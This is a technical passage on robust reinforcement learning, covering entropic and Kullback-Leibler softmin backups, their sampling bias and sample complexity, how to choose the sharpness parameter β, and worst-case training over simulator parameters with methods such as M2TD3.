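The entropic backup takes the logarithm of an expectation, so the simplest sample-based update does not work. With one observed next state, the estimate of the entropic value is −(1/β) log exp(−βV(s′)), which equals V(s′). Temporal-difference learning with this target would learn the ordinary, non-robust value for any β. Averaging the exponential over several next states reduces the bias, but the estimate is still too high on average because −log is convex.

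Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by learning the quantity inside the logarithm,

Z(s, a) = E_{s′∼P₀}[ exp(−β max_a′ Q(s′, a′)) ]

from which Q follows as r − (γ/β) log Z. Their algorithm, robust fitted-Z iteration, works on a fixed dataset of transitions. Given the current estimate Z_k, it computes for each recorded transition from (s, a) to s′ the target

y = exp( −β max_a′ [ r(s′, a′) − (γ/β) log Z_k(s′, a′) ] )

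and fits Z_{k+1} to these targets by least squares. Least squares estimates the mean of y given (s, a), and this mean is exactly what the next iterate should be. The program takes the logarithm only after the regression has done the averaging. It needs no model of the transitions and no search over states, and Z can be a neural network.

The target requires the reward of every action in the next state, including actions missing from the data. The maximum over actions also makes the method better suited to small action sets, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their error bound grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ) and assumes that the data cover every state-action pair that a perturbed model could reach. As stated, this assumption applies only to models within a divergence of β from the nominal one. In the example with β = 0.5, the worst model has a divergence of 1.33, so the adversary may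 reach pairs outside the assumption.

### What a small β protects against

For small β, expanding the logarithm gives

−(1/β) log E[ exp(−βV) ] ≈ E[V] − (β/2) Var[V]

The example has a mean of 7.9 and a variance of 8.49, so at β = 0.1 the approximation is 7.48, close to the exact 7.43. At β = 2 the approximation is −0.59, lower than the value of the worst state, while the exact result is 2.15. The variance formula is therefore unsuitable for approximating a sharp softmin.

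The variance also determines how much harm a small model error can do. Changing the next-state distribution by a small divergence ρ can lower the expected next value by about √(2ρ Var[V]). For ρ = 0.03, roughly the confidence radius for 100 observations in the earlier calculation, the reduction is 0.71. A policy whose next values have low variance is insensitive to such errors in any direction, and a small β favours such policies.

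The soft value also gives a guarantee against larger errors. Suppose the true model has a divergence of at most ρ from the nominal one at every state-action pair. The adversary could have chosen this model and paid for it, so the policy's true value is at least

soft value − γρ / (β(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.03, the deduction is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.27 at β = 1. A sharper softmin reduces the deduction but also lowers the soft value.

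A Kullback-Leibler adversary cannot add next states to which the nominal model gives zero probability, so when that model is deterministic, the entropic backup equals the ordinary one for every β. A robot arm trained this way in a deterministic simulator gains no protection against extra friction or a heavier load. The designer would have to add noise to the simulator, and that noise would determine which errors the agent can withstand.

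### The Kullback-Leibler ball

The hard version of the problem limits the divergence to ρ instead of charging for it. A Lagrange multiplier, written here as 1/β, turns the limit back into a price:

min_{KL(p‖p₀) ≤ ρ} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) = max_{β>0} { −(1/β) log E_{p₀}[ exp(−βV) ] − ρ/β }

Each β on the right gives a valid lower bound, by the same argument as for the deduction above, and the maximum is the best of these bounds. For ρ = 0.03 in the example, the best β is about 0.077 and the worst-case next value is 7.15. The hard ball therefore gives the same softmin, but the algorithm recomputes its sharpness for each state-action pair whenever the values change. Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as a soft form of distributionally robust control in which the designer sets the multiplier in advance.

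The maximisation involves only one number, but a large problem has very many state-action pairs. An alternative is to learn the best multiplier as a function β(s, a), so that similar pairs share what the algorithm has learned. The logarithm causes the same difficulty as before, because most pairs in a dataset occur with only one next state. A second number c removes it. For any positive z,

−(1/β) log z = max_c { c − ( z exp(βc) − 1 )/β }

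With z = E[exp(−βV)], the worst case becomes

max_{β,c} E_{s′∼P₀}[ c − ( exp(β(c − V(s′))) − 1 )/β − ρ/β ]

The nominal model now appears only in a plain average, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of it for any fixed β and c. A program can represent β and c as functions of (s, a) and adjust them to maximise the average of the bracket over all transitions. If the functions are flexible enough, this single optimisation finds the best β and c for every state-action pair. Every choice of β and c gives a lower bound, so functions that are too rigid give a result below the true worst case. Overfitting to a small dataset biases the result upwards.

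*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses a learned dual formulation in an algorithm that collects its own data. It covers φ-divergences, a family that includes Kullback-Leibler, chi-squared and total variation. The algorithm fits the values and the worst-case backup together through a least-squares objective on the dual residual. Value functions that fit well enough remain plausible, and the agent explores optimistically among them. Earlier methods of this type relied on large datasets with broad coverage. This algorithm does not, but it assumes that the adversary can reach only states that the nominal model can also reach. Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared uncertainty sets satisfy this automatically, while total variation requires an additional assumption.

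Learning the multiplier adds a second estimation problem. Zhang and colleagues see avoiding this problem as an advantage of the soft formulation, where β is a constant and Z is the only function to learn.

### When a penalty and a constraint disagree

A penalty and a constraint lead to the same formula, but they are not interchangeable, because a single β does not correspond to a single radius. For small β, the worst model has a divergence of about β² Var[V]/2, so the effective radius is larger where next values vary more.

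Suppose an agent can choose among three actions with the same immediate reward. The wide action is the one from the running example. The narrow action leads to a value of 8.4 or 7.4 with equal probability, and the certain action always leads to 7.8. The table compares β = 0.1 with a ball of radius 0.052, the radius that matches this β for the wide action.

| Action | Nominal next value | Penalty, β = 0.1 | Ball, ρ = 0.052 |
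|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 7.90 | 7.43 | 6.91 |
| Narrow | 7.90 | 7.89 | 7.74 |
| Certain | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.80 |

The penalty favours the narrow action, whereas the ball favours the certain one. At β = 0.1, the penalised adversary changes the narrow action's probabilities by a divergence of only 0.0012, about a fortieth of the divergence for the wide action. It would need β = 0.66 to use the ball's whole radius on the narrow action.

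Even with the radius matched for each state-action pair, the soft and hard values still differ, because the soft value includes the adversary's penalty. For the wide action, the soft value is 6.91 plus a penalty of 0.52. The soft problem is therefore equivalent to a hard one with radii ρ(s, a) and an extra reward of γρ(s, a)/β. Both the radii and the extra reward depend on the values the algorithm must compute, so the designer cannot specify the equivalent hard problem in advance.

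A single multiplier is exact when the constraint instead limits the expected total divergence over an undiscounted episode. Bhole and colleagues write risk-sensitive control as a penalty on the whole trajectory, which is the Lagrangian of this constraint. The adversary then has one budget for the entire episode and can save it for the moment when deviating does the most damage. This uncertainty set is not rectangular, but the penalised problem still has a simple recursion.

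The choice between a radius and a penalty should depend on what the designer knows. Observation counts can be used to set a separate radius for each state-action pair, whereas a constant β applies the same penalty to a pair with ten observations as to one with ten thousand. If there is no basis for choosing a radius, a penalty is easier to compute with, but the designer should check which divergences it produces.

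### An adversary who changes the actions

The same algebra applies when the adversary interferes with the agent's actions instead of the transitions. Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, put a Kullback-Leibler ball around the policy's action probabilities in each state. The worst distribution in the ball is

π̃(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(−β(s) Q(s, a))

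and a one-dimensional search finds β(s). The sum runs over actions, so its cost does not depend on the number of states. If the agent itself uses a Boltzmann policy proportional to exp(Q/α), the adversarial policy is proportional to exp((1/α − β(s))Q). At β(s) = 1/α all actions are equally likely, and with a larger β(s) the adversary prefers the worse ones.

Smirnova and colleagues want to guard against errors in the estimated values during learning, when the agent has little data. They therefore shrink the ball's radius as visits to a state increase, and they prove that the values converge to those of the ordinary optimal policy. As a result, the agent has no lasting protection against a changed environment. This adversary also cannot change a deterministic policy, because the ball around it contains only the policy itself.

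For continuous actions, they replace the softmin with the variance approximation and estimate the variance from the gradient of Q at the policy's mean action. They then change the reward to r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a multiple of this variance. They added the modified reward to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and trained simulated walking robots with five random seeds. Over 100 test trajectories of the final policies, the standard deviation of the return was lower than with the unmodified algorithm by 76 per cent on Hopper and 78 per cent on Walker2D. The average return fell by 1.7 per cent on Hopper and 0.4 per cent on Walker2D, but the reported margins of ±89 and ±48 percentage points are too wide to rule out a large drop.

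The robots were tested in the same simulator they trained in, so the results show more consistent behaviour but not robustness to model errors. It is also unclear why the method works. A reward change of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the optimal policy unchanged if Φ is fixed, because the terms cancel along a trajectory. The steadier behaviour must then come from how Φ changes during training or from its effect on learning.

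### Smoothing a Wasserstein adversary

A Wasserstein adversary can disturb deterministic transitions, which a Kullback-Leibler adversary cannot. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, smooth such an adversary in a gridworld. The adversary moves probability from a nominal next state x to another state s′, at a price of d(x, s′)²/η per unit of probability, where d is the distance between the two. Let U(s′) be the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of s′. Without smoothing, the adversary moves all the probability at x to the state with the lowest U(s′) + d(x, s′)²/η. An entropy term with temperature τ spreads it over several destinations, in proportion to

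exp( −[ U(s′) + d(x, s′)²/η ] / τ )

This is a softmin with sharpness 1/τ. The printed objective has the opposite sign in front of the entropy, which appears to be a slip. Suppose the nominal next square has U = 0.9 and a trap one square away has U = −1. Without smoothing, the adversary pushes the agent into the trap if 1/η is less than the 1.9 drop in U, which requires η to exceed 0.53. For a trap two squares away, η has to exceed 2.1. Schott and colleagues call η the radius of a ball, but it sets the size of a penalty, and the distance the adversary moves the agent varies from state to state.

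Their reason for smoothing is that several distributions may attain the same minimum, which leads to discontinuities and instability in iterative algorithms. This argument is stronger for methods that differentiate through the worst model than for value iteration, where tied distributions give the same backup. The paper's proof that robust value iteration converges also does not require a unique minimiser.

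They compute the worst distribution by Sinkhorn iterations, which alternately rescale the rows and columns of a matrix until their sums match given totals. The printed updates set the totals for the destination states in proportion to exp(−U(s′)/τ). If the updates are implemented as printed, the resulting distribution converges to these proportions regardless of the nominal probabilities and η, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The smoothed problem, however, fixes only the totals for the nominal next states, and the formula above solves it without iteration.

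The gridworld has deterministic moves, a goal worth 1, traps worth −1 and a discount factor of 0.999. With a large η, robust value iteration produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. Schott and colleagues then reduced η wherever the worst-case value fell too low, aiming to preserve at least 30 per cent of the gap between the worst-case and the nominal value. If the nominal value is 0.9 and the worst-case value −1, the threshold is −0.43. With this rule the agent reached the goal while still taking the uncertainty into account. The comparison varies the strength of the adversary but not the temperature, so the improvement is evidence for adapting η to the state rather than for smoothing the minimum.

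## Choosing the sharpness against sampling error and numerical instability

A larger β brings a softmin closer to the worst case, but it also makes the result depend on rarer outcomes. This matters most for the entropic backup, because its weights are transition probabilities that the agent knows only through samples, and a sample may not contain the outcomes that affect the result most.

### One bad state in a hundred

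Suppose the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01. Its entropic value is

−(1/β) log( 0.01 + 0.99 exp(−100β) )

The mean is 99 and the minimum is 0. The entropic value is about 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. From β = 0.1 upwards, the second term hardly matters, so the value is close to log(100)/β.

An agent that draws 50 next states has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, of missing the bad one. Its estimate is then 100 at any β, so a sharper softmin does not make the agent more cautious. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error.

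| β | Exact value | Estimate with one bad state in 50 samples | Average estimate from 50 samples | Samples for a typical error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 99.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 280 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 88.0 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 46.0 | 39.1 | 75.3 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 62.0 | 900 |

As the sharpness β increases, the required number of samples rises steeply and then falls. At moderate sharpness, the value depends on how often the bad state occurs, and a frequency of 1 per cent is hard to estimate precisely. By β = 1, doubling that frequency lowers the value by only 0.7, so the agent mainly needs to discover that the state exists.

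### Why the estimate is too high

Let Z = E[exp(−βV)], and let Ẑ be the average of exp(−βV) over N sampled next states. Ẑ equals Z on average. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

E[ −(1/β) log Ẑ ] ≥ −(1/β) log E[Ẑ] = −(1/β) log Z

The estimated value is therefore too high on average, just as the minimum of a sample is. For large N, the excess is approximately Var[exp(−βV)] / (2βNZ²), which is 490/N in the example at β = 0.1. With 1,000 samples, it is about 0.5. With 50 samples, the formula gives 9.8, but the true excess is 29 because the approximation relies on Ẑ being close to Z.

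Insurers face the same bias when they set premiums from past losses. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) simulates samples of 50 to 500 losses and finds that the estimated risk can be well below the true risk even for large samples, especially if risk aversion is high. The paper corrects the estimate by fitting a distribution with special attention to the tail, so the accuracy of the correction is limited by how well the tail is fitted.

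At high sharpness, a single sample can determine the estimate, because the most extreme sample dominates a sum of exponentials when the exponents are large. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (2014) calls this the linearization effect. If the lowest value occurs once in the sample, the estimate approaches that value plus log(N)/β. The 3.9 in the table is log 50, which reflects the sample size rather than the true frequency of the lowest value.

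*Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) accepts an exponent only if the largest sample contributes no more than half of the sum. In the example, with one bad state among 50 samples, this check limits β to about 0.039. If the sample contains no bad state, all 50 terms are equal, so the check accepts any β and fails to detect that the bad state is missing.

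### Larger batches and multilevel estimators

The simplest remedy is to average over more next states before taking the logarithm. According to *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), existing robust Q-learning and policy-gradient methods typically need on the order of 1/ε samples per update to reach an accuracy of ε.

A multilevel estimator removes the bias while keeping the average batch small. It draws a random level n with probability g(1 − g)ⁿ and collects 2ⁿ⁺¹ next states. It then takes the estimate from the whole batch, subtracts the average of the estimates from its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing n. Finally, it adds the result to an estimate from a single sample. On average, the whole-batch estimate at each level cancels the half-batch estimates at the next, which leaves the value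 that an infinite batch would give.

The choice of g has to balance expected batch size against variance. The expected batch size is 2g/(2g − 1), which is 5 for g = 0.625 and infinite for g ≤ ½. If g is above ¾, large batches are so rare, and their weights so large, that the variance can be infinite. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) therefore uses g between ½ and ¾ and obtains finite-sample guarantees. An earlier version of the algorithm used g below ½ and needed infinitely many samples in expectation.

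Later work truncates the levels, which bounds the batch size but adds a small bias. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) proves a sample complexity guarantee for this approach with Kullback-Leibler sets of any radius. Earlier guarantees required the radius to be small relative to the lowest transition probability. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) applies truncated levels to long-run average rewards, with the number of levels based on the target accuracy.

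These estimators remove the bias, but most batches still contain no bad state, and the occasional batch with one produces a large correction.

### Two time scales and a central limit theorem

An agent can also use only one next state per update if it keeps a running average of exp(−βV) and takes the logarithm of that average. The average must adapt faster than the values to stay current as they change, which requires two step sizes, as in robust TDC.

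Wang and Zhang analyse this design for a simpler backup. For a Kullback-Leibler ball with a small radius ρ, they replace the worst-case next value with

E[V] − √( 2ρ Var[V] )

The fast updates track the averages of V and V², which the algorithm uses to compute the variance. The slow update changes the action values. After n steps, the error of the action values is approximately normal, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n and a covariance that Wang and Zhang give explicitly. In principle, a user can put a confidence interval around a learned robust value. Wang and Zhang report that earlier single-sample methods for the exact problem had either a slower convergence rate or no proven rate.

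The theorem assumes a finite table, a fresh sample for every state-action pair at each step, and a unique best action in every state. It also requires γ(1 + √(2ρ)) < 1, which limits ρ to about 0.006 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00005 at γ = 0.99. With three possible next states, a state-action pair needs about 500 observations before its 95 per cent confidence radius falls below 0.006.

Wang and Zhang tested the algorithm on an inventory problem with γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, slightly outside this condition. The error shrank in proportion to n^−0.49, and the theoretical 95 per cent region contained 92.8 per cent of 1,000 runs. This region surrounds the solution of the approximate backup and does not include the approximation error, which is at most γρ/(1 − γ) times the range of the approximate action values. The approximation error can be large when a bad state is rare. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5,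 the approximation gives 89 and the exact worst case is 78.

### Errors in exponential space

Learning Z directly by regression, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids the bias, but the logarithm magnifies regression errors when Z is small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z can be as small as exp(−β/(1 − γ)), and a small error in Z can become an error up to

exp(β/(1 − γ)) / β

times as large in the value. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 27 for β = 0.1, 297 for β = 0.5 and 22,000 for β = 1.

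For example, let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, so that values lie between 0 and 10. If the next state is worth 0, Z is 1, and a regression error of 0.001 changes the value by only 0.001. If the next state is worth 10, Z is 0.000045, and the same error lowers the value from 10 to 6.9. An equal error in the other direction would make Z negative and the logarithm undefined, which is why Zhang and colleagues require every Z to be at least exp(−β/(1 − γ)). The method is therefore accurate for bad next states and inaccurate for good ones. It may fail to distinguish between actions that lead to values of 8 and 10, since their Z values differ by 0.0003.

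Computer arithmetic adds a separate problem. In double precision, exp(x) overflows for x above about 709 and becomes zero for x below about −745. With β = 10 and all values near 100, every exponential underflows to zero, and the softmin becomes infinite. With values near −100, every exponential overflows. The standard solution is to subtract the lowest value m first:

A_β(v) = m − (1/β) log Σ_i w_i exp( −β(v_i − m) )

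This log-sum-exp shift leaves the result unchanged. The largest exponential is now 1, and any term that still underflows is too small to matter.

The shift fixes rounding problems but not the regression problem. Subtracting the same constant from all values multiplies every Z by the same factor, so the largest Z can still be 22,000 times the smallest. A separate constant for each state-action pair would help. The function c(s, a) in the learned dual for Kullback-Leibler balls provides one, because its optimal value is the entropic value itself. The difficulty then moves to the gradient, which weights each next state by exp(β(c − V)). In the rare-state example at β = 0.1, the bad state has a weight of about 100 and appears once in a hundred samples.

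Without discounting, exponential values can grow or shrink without limit. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studies the long-run average cost, where only the ratios between exponential values matter. Its algorithms estimate one backup from a stretch of experience, divide all values by the largest, and repeat. The paper measures error in the logarithms of the ratios, which corresponds to error in ordinary values.

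A single trajectory of order ε⁻² steps, up to logarithmic factors, is provably enough for an error of ε. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy, and that function approximation assigns one shared parameter to each group of states. The constants grow exponentially with the risk parameter, and for Q-learning one of them may also grow exponentially with the number of states.

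### How many samples entropic risk requires

Zhang and colleagues did not know whether the exponential factor in their bound was unavoidable or an artefact of the proof. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, largely answer this question for tabular problems. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any requested state-action pair. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, then applies the entropic backup repeatedly.

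With S states and A actions, learning the optimal action values to within ε takes at most on the order of

SA exp(β/(1 − γ)) / ( ε² (1 − γ)² β² )

samples, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound that Mortensen and Talebi proved earlier has the same form without (1 − γ)². Their earlier upper bound contained the square of the exponential. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the new bound is lower by a factor of about 22,000. For learning a policy, the gap to the lower bound is larger by up to another factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

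The guarantee still requires about 3 million samples per state-action pair at β = 0.1 and 600 million at β = 1. These figures assume 1,000 pairs, γ = 0.9, an error of 1 on a scale up to 10 and 95 per cent confidence.

The proof also shows which environments are hardest. The relative error of the estimated exponential average can be largest when the worst next state has a probability of about exp(−β/(1 − γ)), or 1 in 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and β = 1. If the worst state is more likely, the exponential bound is too pessimistic. Let X = exp(−βV), and let p be the probability of the next state with the lowest value. Then E[X²] is at most X_max E[X], and E[X] is at least p X_max, so

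E[X²] / E[X]² ≤ 1/p

for every β. The relative sampling error therefore stops growing once β is large enough, which explains the fall in the last column of the table.

### When the ball contains the worst reachable state

The smallest positive transition probability p also appears in the bounds for Kullback-Leibler balls. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a generative model, a table and an estimated nominal model. For a radius ρ of at most 1, their upper bound on the number of samples is of the order

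SA / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² ) · [ min{ exp(2ρ/p), 1 + 2√ρ/p, 2/p } + √ρ/(1 − γ) ]

The factor in front of the bracket is the optimal number for ordinary reinforcement learning. If ρ is below both p and (1 − γ)², the bracket is at most a constant, so robustness costs almost nothing in samples. For ρ between 1 − γ and log(1/p), the lower bound replaces the bracket with

max{ 1, ρ exp(ρ)/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p }

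With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the bracket is about 67 at ρ = 0.1, compared with 1.1 in the lower bound. At ρ = 1, the values are 210 and 27. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

If ρ is at least log(1/p), the problem changes character. A distribution that puts all its probability on one next state s′ has a divergence of log(1/p₀(s′)) from the nominal one, and this is never more than log(1/p). The ball therefore contains every such distribution, and the adversary can send the agent to the worst reachable state with certainty:

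min_{KL(p′‖p₀) ≤ ρ} Σ_s′ p′(s′) V(s′) = min_{s′: p₀(s′) > 0} V(s′)

This is a hard minimum, and the best β in the dual formula is infinite. In the rare-state example, the minimum becomes hard at ρ = log 100 ≈ 4.6.

Wang and colleagues point out that this is the worst-path problem, for which earlier work established an optimal sample size of the order SA/p. This size doesn't depend on ε, because the agent only needs to know which next states are possible. Just below the threshold, the agent also needs to know how likely they are, and the upper bound is of the order SA/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²). For γ = 0.9, p = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is a million samples per state-action pair, compared with about a hundred above the threshold.

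The objective that is easier to estimate is also very pessimistic, because it treats a transition with a probability of one in a million the same as one with a probability of one half. Some state-action pairs can reach this regime at a much smaller radius than others. A ball of radius 3 already gives the hard minimum at any state-action pair whose worst next state has a nominal probability of at least exp(−3), or about 5 per cent.

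### Setting β

When the softmin approximates a hard minimum, the acceptable error determines the required sharpness β. With the entropic backup, the fixed point is at most γ log(1/p)/((1 − γ)β) above the value for the hard minimum over reachable states, where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. For p = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1, β has to be about 41. The factor exp(β/(1 − γ)) in the sampling guarantee is then about 10¹⁸⁰, whereas about 300 samples of a state-action pair are enough to observe a next state of probability 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. An agent that needs this minimum but not its gradient should take the lowest observed value directly.

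The summed softmin over a known list of states avoids this sampling problem because its weights do not depend on transition probabilities. Choosing β then means balancing the log|S|/β bias against the smoothness that gradient methods need.

A designer with a radius ρ in mind can derive β from it. For a small radius, β is approximately √(2ρ/Var[V]), so it falls as the data accumulate and the radius shrinks. This approximation can be poor for rare events. In the rare-state example with ρ = 0.03, it gives β = 0.025, but the worst model at that sharpness has a divergence of 0.16. The correct β is 0.015. Solving the one-dimensional dual problem is therefore safer.

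Zhang and colleagues suggest a β on the scale of 1 − γ for rewards between 0 and 1. The amplification factor exp(β/(1 − γ))/β is lowest at β = 1 − γ. This choice is good for learning but gives limited protection, because values then differ by at most 1/β and the adversary can raise the odds of a bad next state relative to a good one by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7. In the rare-state example, where values range up to 100, the equivalent β is 0.01, and the probability of the bad state rises from 1 to 2.7 per cent.

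Annealing starts with a small β and raises it during training. This makes sense if the goal is a hard minimum, but if β sets the penalty in a soft robust objective, changing it changes the problem. Pan and colleagues proved that the error of Boltzmann backups vanishes as β goes to infinity, but their theorem assumes exact backups and does not establish how fast β may grow when the agent learns from samples. One cautious schedule raises β only while no single sample supplies more than half of the exponential sum. This still fails if the worst state is missing from the data. An algorithm that learns Z must also convert its estimates whenever β changes, because the same Z corresponds to a different value at each β.

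To choose β by validation, the designer trains one policy for each of a few values, runs each policy in environments not used in training, and keeps the β with the best low-end result, such as the lowest or the fifth-percentile return. Validation accounts for effects that the bounds omit, including those of function approximation and the optimiser. It gives no guarantee for environments unlike the held-out ones, and it can miss rare failures. If 1 per cent of episodes end in disaster, 50 test episodes will include no disaster 60 per cent of the time. The final comparison with other methods needs a further set of environments, because tuning β on the environments used for that comparison favours the softmin, as in Song and colleagues' Atari tests.

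## Softmin over contexts and simulator parameters

A designer who does not know the true values of a simulator's parameters, such as floor friction or limb mass, can often give a range for each. Smoothing the minimum over these ranges differs from smoothing it over next states because a context (one setting of the parameters) normally stays fixed for a whole episode, and the ranges contain infinitely many contexts.

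### One softmin per episode or one per step

Let J(π, ω) be the expected discounted return of policy π in context ω (written c earlier). The averaged softmin over contexts is

A_β(π) = −(1/β) log E_ω[ exp(−βJ(π, ω)) ]

where the designer chooses the distribution of ω, often a uniform one. Training on it resembles ordinary training on randomly drawn contexts, except that the bad ones count for more. The softmin acts only once, on the return of a whole episode, so discounting does not multiply its error by 1/(1 − γ). But A_β has no Bellman equation of its own, and the algorithm has to learn a separate value for each context.

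If the softmin goes inside every backup instead, the adversary can pick a new context at each step. With a hard minimum this never raises the value, but with a softmin it can. Consider two problems with γ = 0.9 and two equally likely contexts, A and B, where the reward at each step is 0 or 1 regardless of the agent's action. In the first problem, A gives a reward of 1 on steps 1, 3, 5, …, and B gives a reward of 1 on the other steps. In the second, A gives a reward of 1 at every step and B always gives 0.

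| Problem | Softmin | β = 1 | β = 10 | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take turns to pay | Per episode | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.74 |
| A and B take turns to pay | Per step | 3.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only A pays | Per episode | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Only A pays | Per step | 3.80 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first problem, an adversary who can switch contexts removes all reward, although either fixed context gives reward on half of the steps. In the second problem, switching does not help the adversary, yet the softmin applied at every step is higher than the softmin applied once, because the adversary's penalty accumulates. An adversary who chooses once incurs a penalty of at most log(2)/β for shifting all the weight to B. An adversary who chooses at every step incurs it each time, for a total of up to log(2)/(β(1 − γ)), which is ten times as much. At moderate sharpness, a softmin inside the backup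 can therefore be too pessimistic about contexts that could never alternate and too optimistic about one that is bad throughout.

### How the error grows with the number of parameters

If the return changes smoothly with the context, the error of the averaged softmin has a simple bound. Suppose there are d parameters, each with a range of length D, and the designer weights all contexts in this cube equally. Suppose also that changing every parameter by at most h changes the return by at most Lh. Let m be the policy's lowest return, which it earns in context ω*.

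Choose any ε up to LD. Every context whose parameters all lie within ε/L of those of ω* has a return of at most m + ε. Even if ω* is in a corner of the cube, these contexts fill a smaller cube of side ε/L, whose share of the volume is (ε/(LD))^d. The earlier bound for continuous spaces, m + ε + log(1/p_ε)/β, then becomes

A_β ≤ m + ε + (d/β) log(LD/ε)

When d/β ≤ LD, the best choice is ε = d/β, which gives an error of at most (d/β)(1 + log(βLD/d)).

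The product LD limits how much the return can vary over the whole range. If LD is 1,000 and β = 1, the error is at most 7.9 with one parameter, 20.4 with three and 56 with ten. A return that starts at its minimum in one corner and rises in proportion to the largest parameter nearly attains the bound, with an error of 18.9 for three parameters. The bound does not depend on the number of contexts, whereas the error bound of a summed softmin keeps growing as the grid of contexts becomes finer.

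The constant L is rarely known, but it matters only through its logarithm, and an estimate that is 500 times too large adds about 6.2d/β to the bound. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, derive such a constant for episodes of T steps with rewards between 0 and r_max. If moving the context by a distance h changes the rewards by at most ℓh, and the starting and transition distributions by at most ℓh in total variation, the return changes by at most

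ℓT ( 1 + r_max(T + 1)/2 ) h

They measure h as a Euclidean distance, so L in the cube bound has to be √d times this constant.

The paper's condition rules out deterministic simulators, because transitions to two different next states have a total variation distance of 1 however close the states are. The tumour model to which the paper applies its theory is deterministic, so the smoothness of its return is an additional assumption. Such an assumption can fail in practice. For example, a controller may balance a pole of one mass but drop a slightly heavier one, which makes the return jump.

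The bound also assumes an exact average over the cube. An algorithm that samples contexts at random must first draw one from the bad region. With LD = 1,000 and one parameter, the contexts within 30 of the minimum may make up as little as 3 per cent of the range. About 100 random draws then include at least one of them with 95 per cent probability. With three parameters, the share can be as small as 0.03³, or 27 in a million, and the same probability requires about 110,000 draws. Xie, Wang and colleagues find a similar dependence on the number of parameters even for the average return over a population of patients. With d > 2 parameters, their bound on the loss from training on N sampled patients shrinks only as N^(−1/d), up to a logarithmic factor. Their tumour model has four parameters, so halving the bound requires about 16 times as many patients.

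### A critic that takes the context as input

Searching for the worst context can take far fewer evaluations than covering the range with random ones. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, do this with gradients. Their algorithm, M2TD3, extends TD3, a standard actor-critic method for continuous actions with a deterministic policy μ_θ. The critic Q_φ(s, a, ω) receives the context as an additional input, which is possible because the simulator knows ω during training. The policy itself never sees ω. After a transition from s to s′ in context ω, the critic's target is

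r + γ Q_φ(s′, μ_θ(s′), ω)

The same ω appears in the target and in the value that the critic updates, so the critic learns the policy's return if the context never changes.

For a batch of M recorded states, the algorithm estimates the performance of the policy in a context ω̂ as

J(θ, ω̂) = (1/M) Σ_i Q_φ(s_i, μ_θ(s_i), ω̂)

It then simultaneously takes a gradient step on θ to raise J and one on ω̂ to lower J. The derivative with respect to ω̂ comes from the critic, so the search needs neither a differentiable simulator nor extra episodes. Even with a perfect critic, one inaccuracy remains, because the recorded states come from many contexts, whereas the true return in ω̂ depends on the states that the policy visits in ω̂. Tanabe and colleagues note that the two objectives agree only if the training contexts concentrate at ω̂.

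A single ω̂ can get stuck in a local minimum, making the policy robust around that context while it may fail elsewhere. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. At each update it finds the one with the lowest J, improves the policy against it, and moves only that candidate. To keep the others useful, the algorithm replaces candidate k with a random context if it comes within a distance of 0.1 of another candidate, or if p_k, the share of recent updates in which it was the worst, drops to 5 per cent. After 100,000 steps of data collection in uniformly random contexts, each new episode takes place in a context near candidate k with probability p_k.

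Tanabe and colleagues removed these components one at a time on a pole-balancing task with an unknown pole mass, where the highest possible return is 1,000. The worst-case return was 822 with five candidates, 577 with one and 907 with ten. It was 541 when the method did not replace candidates that were rarely the worst. The standard errors over ten runs were between 89 and 145, so the drops to 577 and 541 are plausible but not certain. Removing the distance rule did not lower the worst-case return.

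M2TD3 still uses a hard minimum over its candidates, and the minimiser jumps. On a simulated two-legged runner with unknown friction, the worst-case friction switched among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training.

### When alternating training diverges

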